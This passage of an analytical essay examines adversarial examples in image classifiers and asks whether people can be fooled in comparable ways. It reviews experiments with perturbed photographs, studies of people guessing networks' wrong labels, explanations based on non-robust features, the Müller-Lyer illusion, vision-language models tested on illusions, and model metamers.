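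Gaziv and colleagues also compared people with a second robustified network, trained separately and not used to build the attack. People needed a perturbation about twice as large to be swayed as often as this network. Veerabadran and colleagues compared biases at the same perturbation budget, so the gaps in the two studies can't be compared directly, but people clearly respond far more to the kind of attack Gaziv and colleagues used.

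That success was not guaranteed, because a budget of 30 is ten times the budget used in training. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training gives a network no direct guidance about pictures outside its training budget. They found large disagreements between robustified networks and people on their own pictures, which also lay outside that budget.

The researchers use the term "wormhole" for a picture that is close to a photograph but that people see as something else. They don't know whether every photograph has a wormhole, or whether a photograph with one that people see as a cat also has one that people see as a crab.

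### How small is a budget of 30?

Each picture was 224 pixels wide and 224 high, with three color values per pixel. That makes 150,528 values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If an attacker spreads an ℓ2 budget of 30 evenly over all of them, each value changes by

30 / √150,528 ≈ 30 / 388 ≈ 0.077

This is about 20 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. An uneven perturbation of the same size has the same root-mean-square change. Two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 levels apart, so the perturbation is less than a quarter of that distance.

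But the attacker can spread the budget unevenly. If the attacker changes only a tenth of the values, each can change by 0.077 × √10 ≈ 0.24, or about 62 levels. A change of that size is easy to see, and a tenth of a picture is enough room for an animal's face. We therefore can't tell from the average change whether the dog in the photograph still looks like a dog.

The 2018 experiment with the spider and the snake allowed every value to change by up to 32 levels. In a picture with 150,528 values, the ℓ2 norm could reach about 49. These earlier perturbations had much less effect on people, even though they were not necessarily smaller.

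### Three standards of correctness

Suppose an attacker perturbs a photograph of a dog toward "cat" and a viewer answers "cat". Whether the viewer has made a mistake depends on how we decide which answer is right.

One standard is whether the person's answer matches the label of the original picture. Gaziv and colleagues use it to count "errors" (their quotation marks), and Elsayed and colleagues used the same working rule. It is easy to apply and reasonable as long as the perturbation is too small to change the content of the picture. But it gives the wrong result if the content does change, for example if an attacker replaces the panda with a photograph of a gibbon.

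Another standard is what people would say if they had unlimited time. Many technical definitions come close to this. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) requires an adversarial example to keep the class that a "ground truth" classifier gave the original, and interprets that ground truth as the way a human would classify the data. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) has a similar requirement, and notes that the ground truth itself then has no adversarial perturbations. If people supply the ground truth, people in general can't be fooled, which is why Elsayed and colleagues avoided a definition of this kind. A hurried viewer can still be wrong by this standard, because she might change her answer after a longer look. A viewer who disagrees with everyone else can also be wrong.

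Gaziv and colleagues repeated their untargeted test with viewing times of up to 800 milliseconds and found little change between 100 and 800. The perturbations' influence on people is more impressive because it doesn't depend on a brief glimpse, but this also makes the answers harder to count as mistakes. If people still see a cat after a longer look, they would probably say "cat" with unlimited time too, and the unlimited-time standard would make that the right answer. This inference isn't certain, because 800 milliseconds is still less than a second and the test used a budget of 20, though a larger budget is unlikely to make the dog easier to see.

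We could also judge the answer by what the picture now depicts. This can differ from what people say they see, because everyone might overlook something. A photograph of a black dog asleep on a black sofa depicts a dog even if every viewer takes the dog for a cushion. But an altered photograph no longer records only what was in front of the camera, and it is hard to decide what it depicts without asking how it looks to careful viewers. So for strongly perturbed pictures, the depiction standard will usually agree with the unlimited-time standard.

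Gaziv and colleagues told people to choose the category that best described the picture. If the perturbed picture looks like a cat, someone who presses "cat" has followed the instructions correctly. The same answer would have been wrong if the question had been which animal stood in front of the camera. The experiment didn't ask that, though the viewer may well have a false belief about it, since people normally assume that a realistic picture of a cat began with a real cat.

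Perturbations from robustified networks can also help people judge correctly. *L-WISE* (2024) used such a network to enhance the pictures from which people learned unfamiliar categories, and selected the pictures so that the hard ones came later. Learners finished training sooner and then classified new, unaltered pictures more accurately. Because the two methods were used together, the gain doesn't show how much the perturbations contributed. But being swayed by a perturbation isn't a mistake in itself.

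### How the standard changes the count

Bartoldson and colleagues measured the disagreement in a test with people. They attacked their best network with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on the 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as horse, ship and truck. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the network failed on 2,629 of the pictures.

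Three members of the research team then classified all 2,629 altered pictures at their own pace, over several days. GPT-4, a language model that also accepts pictures, classified them too. The three people were told that the pictures were perturbed and asked to guess the label, so they had good reason to look past the alteration. The reported scores imply that they averaged about 64 percent correct, while GPT-4 got 44 percent. People did much better on the unaltered versions.

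In a separate test in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people detected perturbations with this same budget more than 80 percent of the time. But knowing that somebody has altered a picture is evidently different from knowing that it originally showed a horse.

Bartoldson and colleagues called an altered picture valid if one person identified its original class with high confidence, or if any two of the four participants (GPT-4 included) identified it at all. That left 727 invalid pictures. For 39 percent of these, or about 284, the network and most of the people agreed on a wrong label. The researchers call these pictures deceptive, and many clearly show an object of the wrong class. The rest are ambiguous, with no clear object of the right class.

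| Treatment of the altered pictures | Network's errors | Average person's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original label on all 10,000 | 2,629 (26.3%) | 954 (9.5%) |
| Leave out the 727 invalid pictures | 1,902 (20.5%) | about 330 (3.5%) |
| Leave out only the ambiguous pictures, and relabel each deceptive one as what most people saw | 1,902 (about 20%) | about 330 to 420 (3.4 to 4.4%) |

The top two rows are calculated from scores that Bartoldson and colleagues report. The bottom row is an estimate of what the depiction standard would give. Its figure for people is a range because one of the three may have disagreed with the other two about each deceptive picture.

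When answers are scored against the original labels, about two thirds of the people's errors, but only a little over a quarter of the network's, are on invalid pictures, which may no longer show the labeled object.

These counts are rough. The same three people helped decide which pictures were invalid, so removing those pictures was bound to raise their own score. They also never saw the 7,371 altered pictures that the network got right. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get all of those right too. But some of them may also have stopped looking like their labels, and the depiction standard would then count the network's "correct" answers as errors.

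Even by the most generous count, the network still got 1,902 pictures wrong when at least some participants could identify the original object. The human errors in the table don't measure how well an attack on people would work because, as Bartoldson and colleagues point out, the attack was aimed at the network, and people only looked at the results.

### Images made to divide two people

Gaziv and colleagues pooled the answers of many viewers, so their results are little help in judging whether one person can be fooled by pictures that wouldn't fool another. Reznik and colleagues mention neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's earlier suggestion that each person's vision may have its own weaknesses, which stay hidden because it is hard to aim an attack at one individual.

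In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make nearly 20,000 handwritten digits and showed them to people online. About half were digits that two networks would classify differently, for example as a 3 and as a 7, and the rest were digits for which a single network gave two answers about equal probability. People had no time limit and could answer with any digit from 0 to 9. Tuning networks on everybody's answers made them about 20 percentage points more accurate at predicting answers to these pictures. Tuning a network on one person's answers added about 5 points for that person, and it helped for 241 of the 246 participants analyzed.

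Wei and colleagues tested the manipulation in the laboratory on 18 people, arranged in 18 overlapping pairs. Each person first classified about 500 digits, and the researchers tuned a network to that person's answers. For each pair, they then generated about 180 new digits that one person's network classified as, for example, a 3 and the other's as a 5. If the networks copied the two people well enough, the people would disagree in the same way.

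The researchers counted a picture as a success if the two people chose different target digits, regardless of who chose which. By this measure, the personalized pictures succeeded only about 3 percentage points more often than the first-round pictures. But among the successes, the share in which each person chose the digit meant for that person rose by about 12 points. Both gains were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

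The first-round pictures were not made for any particular pair, so they would probably divide people in the intended direction about half the time. A gain of 12 points would raise that to about 62 percent, with many disagreements still going in the opposite direction. This is weak control over an individual, although it required only about 500 answers from each person.

Wei and colleagues manipulated people's answers without having to make anyone wrong. When two people disagree about a picture, neither has made a clear mistake, because the generator produced it near the boundary between two digits and it has no original label. Other people may disagree about it however long they look, and it may be equally good as a 3 and as a 5.

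### What an undisputed mistake would require

The network that labeled the panda a gibbon was wrong by every standard. The photograph started as a panda, people with plenty of time to look still see a panda, and the picture still depicts one. The closest human case is the spider that people briefly took for a snake, but that mistake needed an exposure of less than a tenth of a second. Gaziv and colleagues got much larger effects under easier viewing conditions, though possibly because they had put a recognizable cat where the dog had been.

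The parity argument requires the same standard for people and machines. If "cat" is the right answer for a person because the picture now looks like a cat, it is also the right answer for a network. Judging both by the original label instead would count many more human answers as errors, but those errors are less like the panda case and more like failing to guess what was on a canvas before an artist painted over it.

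Gaziv and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that an attacker can often choose what people will report, even without access to their brains. People are therefore attackable in the sense that they can be manipulated. The experiment gives less support to premise (4), that attacks would make people behave unintelligibly. This would be true even if every changed answer were a mistake, because people can be wrong without being unintelligible.

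Researchers could settle part of the question about mistakes by showing people the same perturbed photographs with no time limit and asking what each picture looks like and what the camera originally recorded. If most people took back "cat" after a longer look, their earlier answers would be mistakes by the unlimited-time standard as well as by the original label. If they still said the picture looked like a cat but worked out that it had once been a dog, their answers would describe it better than its label does.

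## Can people anticipate how networks misread adversarial images?

Premise (1), that AI systems behave unintelligibly under optimized attack, may be false, although the parity reply assumes it for the sake of argument. If people who know nothing about neural networks can look at an adversarial example and tell which wrong label a network gave it, the error is more intelligible than it seems.

### Guessing the machine's answer

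Zhou and Firestone tested this in eight online experiments with 1,800 people in total. In most of them, participants read about a machine that identifies what pictures show but sometimes gives surprising answers. They then saw pictures that had produced surprising answers and guessed what those answers were.

The main set contained 48 nonsense pictures. Other researchers had made them by repeatedly altering patterns and keeping the versions that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labeled most confidently. AlexNet labeled a round golden blob a bagel, for example. When participants chose between AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from another picture in the set, they picked AlexNet's label 74 percent of the time. They tended to reject it for only 3 pictures.

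People could pick AlexNet's label by color alone, since a golden blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel. So Zhou and Firestone replaced the random label with AlexNet's second choice, which for the blob was "pretzel". Agreement with AlexNet's first choice fell to 62 percent, still better than guessing. They also showed people all 48 labels at once. For 63 percent of the pictures, AlexNet's label was among the five that people chose most often, compared with about 10 percent by chance. The results hardly changed when the researchers stopped asking people to think like a machine and just asked "What is this?"

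Another experiment used eight pictures that look like colored television static, which networks had labeled as robins, centipedes and so on. Participants saw all eight together with one label and five ordinary photographs of the labeled object, and picked the static that fitted best. Their choices matched the network's label 29 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent by chance, and they did better than chance on every picture. A very close look at the static can reveal a small object-like patch, often near the middle. Accuracy rose during the session. Zhou and Firestone suggest that familiarity helps, though participants could also have ruled out pictures they had already used.

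The remaining experiments used visibly perturbed pictures of recognizable things: handwritten digits, photographs with a small altered patch in one corner, and computer models of solid objects with a misleading surface texture. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the famous panda photograph, and they attribute this to the limits of human eyesight rather than to the way people recognize objects. They may be right, but their results still don't cover the panda photograph, which is the standard example of a machine being fooled.

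### How most people can beat chance and still be wrong

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalyzed these data and found much less agreement than the original report suggests. Zhou and Firestone had mainly reported how many participants matched the network more often than chance, whereas Dujmović and his co-authors calculated how often participants matched it on average.

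| Pictures and choices | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense pictures: network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Nonsense pictures: network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Nonsense pictures: 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Nonsense pictures: 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Television static: eight pictures for each label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
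| Perturbed digits: nine other digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with an altered patch: two labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Solid objects: two labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The two measures can differ this much because, when there are many options, a participant needs only a few matches to beat chance. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, someone who guesses will match the network about once. Suppose that 90 out of 100 participants match it on 5 pictures each and the other 10 never match it. Then 90 percent of participants are above chance, but only 450 of the group's 4,800 answers match, so average agreement is about 9 percent.

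Even blindfolded participants would do fairly well on the original measure. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with at least two matches, plus half of those with exactly one. By luck alone, about 26 percent of people would get two or more matches and about 37 percent would get exactly one, which gives a score of

26 + 37 / 2 ≈ 45 percent

The real score of 88 percent is far above 45 percent, so the agreement is not due to chance. Average agreement of 10 percent is nearly five times what guessing would produce. But people still failed to choose AlexNet's label for nine pictures in ten, and none of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments matched it on at least half the pictures.

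Agreement also varied widely between pictures. One that AlexNet labeled a chain-link fence looks like a chain-link fence. Another contains the repeating rectangles of a computer keyboard, but these could also belong to other objects. Dujmović and colleagues found that agreement was no better than chance on 21 of the 48 pictures. When the labels are ranked by how many people chose them, AlexNet's comes ninth or tenth on average.

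### Tempting alternatives and less helpful pictures

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using broad features such as color or curvature to rule out labels that didn't fit. They tested this with ten of the same pictures and four possible answers for each. For example, AlexNet had labeled a picture containing a fluorescent orange curve "volcano". Half of the 200 participants chose between "volcano" and three random labels, while the other half chose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can involve a glowing orange curve. Participants chose AlexNet's label 49.8 percent of the time when the alternatives were random, but only 28.5 percent of the time when the alternatives were plausible. Guessing would give 25 percent.

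So people could usually see what kind of thing the network might have named, but they could hardly tell which label it had chosen. AlexNet had picked "volcano" out of 1,000 labels with more than 99 percent confidence. That figure may overstate the contrast, because the final step of such a network exaggerates the lead of the top label. Zhou and Firestone note that the same calculation, applied to the votes of a human crowd, could also give a high "confidence". The 28.5 percent agreement came under deliberately hard conditions, since the researchers picked the tempting labels by their own judgment. Zhou and Firestone's test with AlexNet's second choice was easier, but it showed that people can make some finer distinctions.

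The choice of picture matters as much as the choice of labels. The makers of the nonsense pictures had produced five for each category, all of which fooled the network. Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five "penguins" looked most like a penguin and which looked least like one, and did the same for nine other categories. New participants tried to guess the labels. They did far better than chance on the best pictures and worse than chance on the worst, which is unsurprising for the worst pictures because the researchers had selected them for not resembling their labels. But the network was equally confident about both kinds, so the resemblance that people used was not what made it answer "penguin".

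For other attacks, agreement disappeared even when the images weren't selected for poor resemblance. People were at chance on noise-like pictures that a digit-reading network had labeled as numbers. The researchers also made their own television static, using AlexNet and a newer network, ResNet-18. Participants asked to choose the right one of three pictures never did better than chance. These pictures were made with a different method from the earlier static, so the finding doesn't contradict that result, but it shows how much that result depends on the method.

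Dujmović and colleagues chose 20 pictures on which ten networks largely agreed, because pictures that fool many networks might contain something more meaningful. When the alternative labels were tempting, people picked the networks' label slightly less often than expected by chance. They agreed with one another more than with the networks, which suggests that they saw something in common in the pictures, but not what the networks responded to.

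The limits of human eyesight can't explain all of this. The best and worst penguin images came from the same procedure, and some attacks succeed just by changing an object's color or pose. People can see those changes but ignore them when deciding what the object is.

### Useful patterns that people overlook

One influential explanation is that networks rely on real regularities that people don't notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. If y is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, they measure how useful a feature is by

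usefulness = average of y × f(x)

usefulness under attack = average of the lowest value of y × f(x + δ) that an allowed perturbation δ can produce

In an invented example, a measure of how pointed the ears are might have a usefulness of 0.6, which an attacker can reduce only to 0.5. A faint texture spread over the whole picture might have a usefulness of 0.4, which an attacker can turn into −0.4. The texture is a non-robust feature because it helps with ordinary pictures, but a small perturbation can make it point to the wrong answer. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both features.

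To show that such features exist, the researchers took small training pictures from ten classes, perturbed each toward a randomly chosen class, and relabeled it as that class. The labels would look like nonsense to a person, since a picture that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". But a new network trained only on these pictures classified 63.3 percent of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training and the 10 percent expected from guessing.

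A stricter version used a fixed rule, such as relabeling every dog as a cat. A network that learned from the visible animals would label ordinary dogs as cats and get almost everything wrong. The network trained on these labels still scored 43.7 percent, so it must have learned mostly from the perturbations, and the patterns it learned must also be present in ordinary pictures.

This would explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar pictures tend to find the same useful patterns. Ilyas and colleagues found some support for this. The kinds of network that learned best from the relabeled pictures were also more vulnerable to attacks built on the original network. But they acknowledge that there may be other causes, and mention an attack that doesn't exploit useful patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial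 bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular network.

A pattern can be useful without being a property of the objects in the picture. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that researchers had overlooked a third possibility besides signal and noise: artifacts. A lens flare in a photograph helps us work out where the lamp was, even though the camera produced the ring of colored light and it was never in the room. A network's own processing might likewise produce patterns that help it predict the label "cat" without corresponding to anything we would call a feature of cats.

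However, Buckner warns against calling a pattern an artifact just because people can't see it. Some birds have an extra type of color receptor and can see striking contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. Those contrasts are real and may matter a great deal to a potential mate. If networks resemble those birds, our failure to anticipate their answers reflects the limits of our vision as much as any defect in theirs.

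Buckner suggests separating the two cases by checking whether very different methods find the same pattern, and whether changing the pattern changes the thing it supposedly belongs to. Transfer between networks is some evidence of the first kind, but networks with similar designs could share an artifact, as cameras with similar lenses produce similar flares. A pattern may also predict the label only by coincidence in one collection of pictures. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes such patterns from those connected to features people use.

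### Recognizable shapes in the noise

Some perturbations contain more recognizable features than they appear to. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) reasoned that each network's perturbation mixes meaningful changes with noise specific to that network, so averaging perturbations from many networks should cancel the noise. For each of 200 photographs, they averaged 2,700 perturbations from 270 networks. They showed people the averaged perturbation without the photograph and asked them to pick one of 20 labels. People chose correctly about 80.7 percent of the time, while guessing would be right 5 percent of the time.

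But the right answer in this test was the object in the original photograph, not the label a network would give the perturbed picture. The attacks were untargeted, and the averaged perturbations mostly looked like a negative of the object, which weakens its outline when added to the photograph. In one example, people can make out a frog in the perturbation, and subtracting that pattern from a photograph of a tree frog made a network label the picture "African chameleon". Somebody who saw the pattern could foresee that the network might stop labelling the picture "tree frog", but would have little reason to expect a chameleon.

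The recognizable part contributes to the attack. When Menn and colleagues kept only the part of the perturbation inside the object's outline, the average accuracy of four test networks fell from 81.8 percent to between 32 and 37 percent. Keeping only the part outside the outline lowered it to between 61 and 69 percent. By contrast, *Adversarial alignment* (2023) reports that attacks on most networks alter the surroundings at least as much as the object. Menn and colleagues' averaging may have removed many background changes specific to one network.

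For targeted attacks, Menn and colleagues give only examples. Their averaged attacks gave a Siamese cat orange fur and stripes as it moved toward "tiger", and gave a hen a larger, redder comb as it moved toward "cock". A person would expect these changes. The researchers chose closely related animals because there are many ways to make a car more like a snake, and different networks' changes would cancel out in the average. An ordinary attack uses one network or a few, and its perturbation usually looks like noise.

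### Newer vision models

AlexNet and the other networks in these guessing experiments are now outdated, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiments with vision models from 2025 or 2026. Recent work suggests that the underlying problem remains. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) write that researchers still don't agree on why adversarial examples exist. They propose that networks store more features than they have room for, so the features overlap and a small change to one disturbs others. If so, a wrong label might come from interference inside the network rather than from anything a person could find in the picture.

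*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the set of pictures that a network assigns to a category with the set that people would accept, and finds that the network's set has far more dimensions, so a picture can vary in many more independent ways without losing its label. If so, most pictures that a network labels as cats look nothing like cats, and the nonsense pictures that people can decipher are a small and unusual sample.

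*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Ali Borji, July 2026) reversed the usual attack by making large changes to an image while keeping the network's correct answer the same. As the changes grew, objects dissolved into colored noise, but the network kept the original label every time with almost complete confidence. In a small test, five people's accuracy fell from 85 percent on unaltered pictures to 8 percent on the most heavily altered ones.

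That last figure comes from only 12 answers, of which ten were "cannot tell", one was right and one was wrong. Zhou and Firestone's participants had to choose a label, and Borji's might also have beaten chance if they had been forced to guess. Borji's participants did just as badly with random noise of the same size, so the attack did not exploit a special weakness in people. Strangely, the network could still give the label of a picture that they could no longer read.

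Other networks could not read most of these pictures either. When Borji showed a second network pictures made with the first, the second gave the same label as the first about 97 percent of the time for handwritten digits, 36 percent for small color photographs and 10 percent for larger photographs. Guessing among the ten classes would also match about 10 percent of the time. The first network's answers were therefore as hard for another network to match as for people, which a general difference between human and machine vision can't explain.

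Borji also tested a small self-attention network and a robustified network. The self-attention network's pictures were even harder for other networks, and the robustified network kept its labels as reliably as an ordinary one. These models are much smaller than the leading vision systems of 2026, so the result may not apply to those systems. In their main test of robustified networks, Reznik and colleagues found none that classifies pictures as people do. They used simulated answers to check that the test could have found one. Such a network would have agreed with people on about 85 to 88 percent of the pictures aimed at it, instead of about half.

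### Guessing a label and understanding it

Someone can predict an answer without understanding it. Suppose a meaningless-looking sticker makes a network label everything a toaster. A person who has watched this happen ten times can predict the eleventh answer from the pattern alone, without attributing any belief to the network. We can also understand an answer we failed to predict, as with the volunteers who took an altered image of a spider for a snake.

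A network's answer is intentionally intelligible only if we can find beliefs and desires that would make it reasonable, and have some reason besides the answer itself to attribute them to the network. We don't need to know the mechanism, which we rarely know for people either. If people guess the answer correctly by noticing something the network also responds to, their guess can give us such a reason.

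Zhou and Firestone offer an interpretation of this kind. People distinguish between looking like a dog and appearing to be one. A cloud, for example, can look like a dog without anyone thinking that it is a dog. AlexNet could not express this distinction, because it had to give every picture one of its 1,000 labels. We could therefore interpret "bagel" as the answer of a system that takes the golden blob to look more like a bagel than like anything else on its list. On this interpretation the answer is sensible, and people's success at guessing it gives the interpretation some independent support.

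The same interpretation works badly for the worst penguin or the static that nobody could match to a label. We could still say that the network took the static to look like a robin, but our only evidence would be its answer. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the better explanation is that training made the network sensitive to a faint pattern that tends to occur in images of robins. This explains the error from the design stance. Perhaps we could also say that the network has a belief about the pattern, as we might say that a bird has beliefs about colors we can't see. But Buckner notes that explanations based on features nobody can grasp may never give people a sense of understanding, even if they predict well.

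Premise (1) is therefore doubtful for the golden blob and much more plausible for the panda. An objector who relies on the premise should choose examples with faint perturbations or unreadable pictures, and can't count every bizarre label as evidence that no interpretation fits.

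## Are illusions and other exploits of people comparable to adversarial attacks?

According to premise (4) of the parity reply, optimized attacks would make people behave unintelligibly. The premise covers any kind of optimized attack, not only photographs perturbed with the help of networks, and people are vulnerable to other inputs too. Visual illusions affect almost everyone, flashing lights can cause seizures, and a rigged game can push players toward one choice. If these cases work as adversarial attacks do, the evidence for (4) may be stronger than the experiments with perturbed photographs suggest.

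In a typical white-box attack on an image classifier, the attacker finds the input by optimization, can choose the wrong label in advance, and usually succeeds. The classifier takes in nothing but pictures, so nobody can warn it, and it has no way to check its own answer. We can ask about each human case:

- Did somebody find the input by optimization?
- Does it steer people to a response chosen in advance?
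- Does it work on most people?
- Does it still work on people who know about it?
- Can people detect the error and correct for it?

### An illusion that survives measurement

In 1889, the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer described two lines of equal length that look unequal. One line has ordinary arrowheads. The other has reversed arrowheads, whose fins spread outward like the branches of a Y, and it looks longer. Amir and Firestone (2025) review the many attempts to explain the effect in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*. One theory is that the visual system treats the fins as corners of rooms and buildings and adjusts the apparent length for distance. Another is that it averages over the whole figure, which really is longer when the fins spread outward. Several mechanisms may contribute.

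Anyone who draws the Müller-Lyer figure can make either line look longer by putting the outward fins on it. Müller-Lyer didn't find the figure by optimization, but it can still be used to steer people, if only in their judgments of length.

Researchers dispute whether the Müller-Lyer illusion works on everyone. In 1901, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers gave Murray Islanders in the Torres Strait a sliding version of the figure and asked them to make the two lines equal. They all set the lines to clearly different lengths, though the effect was weaker than in English adults. In the 1960s, Segall and co-authors tested more than a dozen societies. They reported a strong illusion among American students, a weak one in many other places, and almost none among the San, a hunter-gatherer people in southern Africa. They proposed that people acquire the illusion by growing up among square-cornered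 buildings.

Amir and Firestone think this is almost certainly false. The illusion also occurs in other animals, in senses other than vision, in figures without straight lines, and in people born blind who later gained sight. The statistics of natural scenes are enough to produce it. They also find the cross-cultural data inconsistent, since two forest-dwelling groups that Rivers later tested in India experienced a stronger illusion than the English did. The argument isn't over, because more recent tests found that people in rural Namibia see other figures very differently from city dwellers. But even Segall's results suggest that the Müller-Lyer illusion affects most people to some degree.

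People who know about the Müller-Lyer illusion still see it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used this to argue that the mind contains modules, specialized systems that can draw only on certain information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* calls this restriction informational encapsulation and gives the illusion as its classic illustration. Someone who has measured the lines believes they are equal, and if the visual system could use that belief, the lines should start to look equal. They don't, so Fodor inferred that the visual system can't use it. He concluded that knowledge can leave appearances "peculiarly unaffected", and he hoped to show that scientists with rival theories could still make the same observations.

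Critics have attacked this account in two ways. McCauley and Henrich (2006), in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability*, suggest that years of experience might change how the lines look even if learning a fact today does not, a possibility they call diachronic penetrability. This reply is stronger if upbringing affects the illusion, which Amir and Firestone dispute. Stokes and Bergeron, in *Modular architectures and informational encapsulation*, argue that theories that insist on encapsulation conflict with cases in which thought seems to influence perception, while theories that give it up no longer explain much by calling a system a module.

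One illusion can't settle that debate, because it shows only that one piece of knowledge doesn't change how one thing looks. But both criticisms are consistent with the lines still looking unequal after someone measures them, and the comparison with adversarial attacks depends only on that fact.

Measuring changes what people believe and do. A carpenter who has measured the two lines will cut boards of equal length, even if the lines still look unequal. Unlike AlexNet, people can judge that something is different from how it looks.

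### Do vision-language models have the same illusions?

A vision-language model takes in pictures and text and answers in text, so researchers can ask it both which line looks longer and which line is longer. They can also tell it the truth before asking. But its training data includes famous illusions and their explanations, so it may give the human answer because it recognizes the figure.

Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, tested this with pictures that resemble ten known illusions but lack the trick. In his version of the Müller-Lyer figure, one line really was much longer than the other, and the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit became an ordinary duck. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, the leading models among the eight he tested, treated most of these pictures as illusions, and all or nearly all of them when the question began with "In the following visual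 illusion". They also described some of the plain control pictures as illusions.

Ullman had only one such picture for each illusion, and he didn't test people, because the right answers were obvious. He concedes that someone who knows the illusions might glance at one of his pictures and say the two squares are equally bright. But they would see the mistake if they looked again.

Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, studied the same problem in newer models. He drew 300 new pictures of 25 illusions and showed them to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each illusion had a normal version, a reversed version, and a control without the elements that cause the illusion. In the reversed Müller-Lyer figure, for example, the fins change places, so the other line should look longer. Watanabe asked about each picture in eight ways,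 ranging from stating a falsehood first to stating the true answer first, and collected 460,800 answers. He tested each model with and without the option to reason in text before answering.

When he asked which line was actually longer, or an equivalent question about another figure, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1 percent of the time. When he told the models the truth and asked how the picture looked, they gave the illusory answer in 71 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the model and setting.

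Those high figures partly reflect the wording. "The two lines are the same length. Even so, which line looks longer?" invites the model to name one of them. For questions that compare two sides, Watanabe therefore calculated

D = answers naming the side that looks larger to people / all answers naming a side

A model that always answers "top" is right about one version of the illusion and wrong about the reversed version, so its D is 0.5. When Sonnet could reason before answering, its D was 0.85 even after Watanabe had stated the truth. Its answers on 16 of the 25 illusions depended on the elements that cause the illusion in people. Haiku without reasoning stayed close to 0.5.

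In another condition, Watanabe falsely said that the side opposite the illusion was larger. Sonnet's answers usually followed his false statements on the control pictures, but usually followed the illusion on the illusion pictures. This looks a lot like Fodor's observation about people.

But some controls also produced the illusory answer. The Kanizsa figure consists of disks with wedges cut out, arranged so that people see a triangle that isn't drawn. When Watanabe turned the wedges outward, which removes the triangle for people, the models still reported one 90 to 100 percent of the time. They also reported motion in altered versions of two patterns, although people see motion only in the originals. Conversely, the vertical-horizontal illusion, in which an upright line looks longer than a level line of the same length, had no consistent effect on either model once Watanabe had stated the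 truth.

An illusion that people and a model share is weak evidence that they process the picture in the same way. Watanabe's reversed versions of the Müller-Lyer figure show that the models don't merely recognize it and always name the same line. But the models may have learned from text that people call the line with outward fins longer, and Watanabe accepts that his data can't distinguish this from a visual effect. He also tested only one company's models and collected no human data.

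Illusions that only models have are easier to interpret. A model that finds a triangle where people see none has probably answered from the general shape of a famous figure. None of this is direct evidence about attacks, because nobody optimized these pictures to fool either models or people. But the models' errors on Ullman's pictures are closer to the panda case than the shared illusions are, because people with time to look don't make those errors.

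### Different stimuli that look the same

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, equal lines look different. Metamers are physically different stimuli that a system responds to in the same way. The classic examples are colors, and Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, describe how they helped to reveal that human color vision depends on three types of sensor. Each type adds up the light that reaches it:

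response = sum over all wavelengths of E(λ) × s(λ)

E(λ) is the amount of light at wavelength λ, and s(λ) is the sensor's sensitivity to that wavelength. A light measured at 31 wavelengths takes 31 numbers to describe, but the eye reduces them to three. That leaves 28 independent ways to change the light without changing any of the three responses, as long as the amount at each wavelength doesn't fall below zero. This is why a mixture of red and green light can look exactly like pure yellow light.

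Screens work because different mixtures of light can look the same to people. Engineers can calculate which mixture will produce a given color for most viewers, and even viewers who know how the screen works can't see the difference. Detecting it takes an instrument. With colored objects, a change of lighting can also reveal the difference, as when two fabrics match in a shop but not in daylight.

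Networks have metamers too, and most of them look like nothing to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started with random noise x and repeatedly changed it to

minimize ‖A(x) − A(x₀)‖

Here x₀ is a natural picture, and A gives the activations (the internal numbers) at one stage of the network. The researchers also scaled the distance by a normalizing factor. If the activations match at one stage, they match at every later stage, so the network gives the finished image the same label as the natural picture. This optimization resembles those that produce adversarial examples, but it aims to keep the network's response the same while everything else is free to change.

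People then sorted the images into 16 categories. They recognized metamers from the networks' early stages, but did little better than chance (about 6 percent) on those from the latest stages. This held for all ten ordinary vision networks in the main tests. Many of the late-stage images looked like noise. Results were similar for speech, where people had to pick the spoken word from 793 options.

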